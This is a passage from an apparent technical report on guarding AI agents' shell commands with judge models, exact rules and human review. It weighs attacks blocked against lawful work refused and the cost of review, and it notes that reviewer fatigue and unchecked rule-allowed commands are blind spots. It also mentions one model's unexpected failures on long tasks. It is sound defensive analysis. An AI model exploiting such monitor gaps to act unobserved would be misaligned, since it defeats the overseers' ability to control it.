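| None | none | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

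The strict judge prevented most attacks, but the agent lost more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The agent lost few tasks with the lenient judge, but that judge's apparent benefit may be due to chance.

Refusals also change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that recordings of an agent without a monitor aren't enough to predict how well a monitor will work. The replayed runs in Tether's tests have the same limitation, because the agent could not respond to a refusal.

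People can review the refusals, but in the example with 10,000 commands, reviewing 209 refusals at two minutes each would take about seven hours. A reviewer who finds that 96% of the refusals were mistakes may soon start to approve everything.

The labour of writing and updating rules is harder to measure. For the probabilistic check, somebody has to define how each shell command affects confidentiality, for instance whether it copies, merges or redacts data. Engineers must also test each judge and redaction tool on examples with known answers. To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails at most 1% of the time, they need 299 tests with no failures. They have to repeat the tests when the tool changes or when the agent starts handling a new kind of document.

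Rules also need updating when agents behave in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. People who write formal rules would have to respond similarly.

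A designer can reduce most of these problems by using slow or fallible checks only where exact rules can't decide. Suppose exact rules can safely allow 9,500 of the 10,000 commands, such as those that only read public files, and all 10 violations are among the other 500. With the same error rates, the judge would still miss one violation, but it would wrongly refuse only about 10 lawful commands instead of 200. The judge might do worse on these 500 because they are the difficult cases, but even if it wrongly refused 10% of the lawful ones, that would be only 49 commands. However, the exact rules must be right about the other 9,500, because the judge never checks them.
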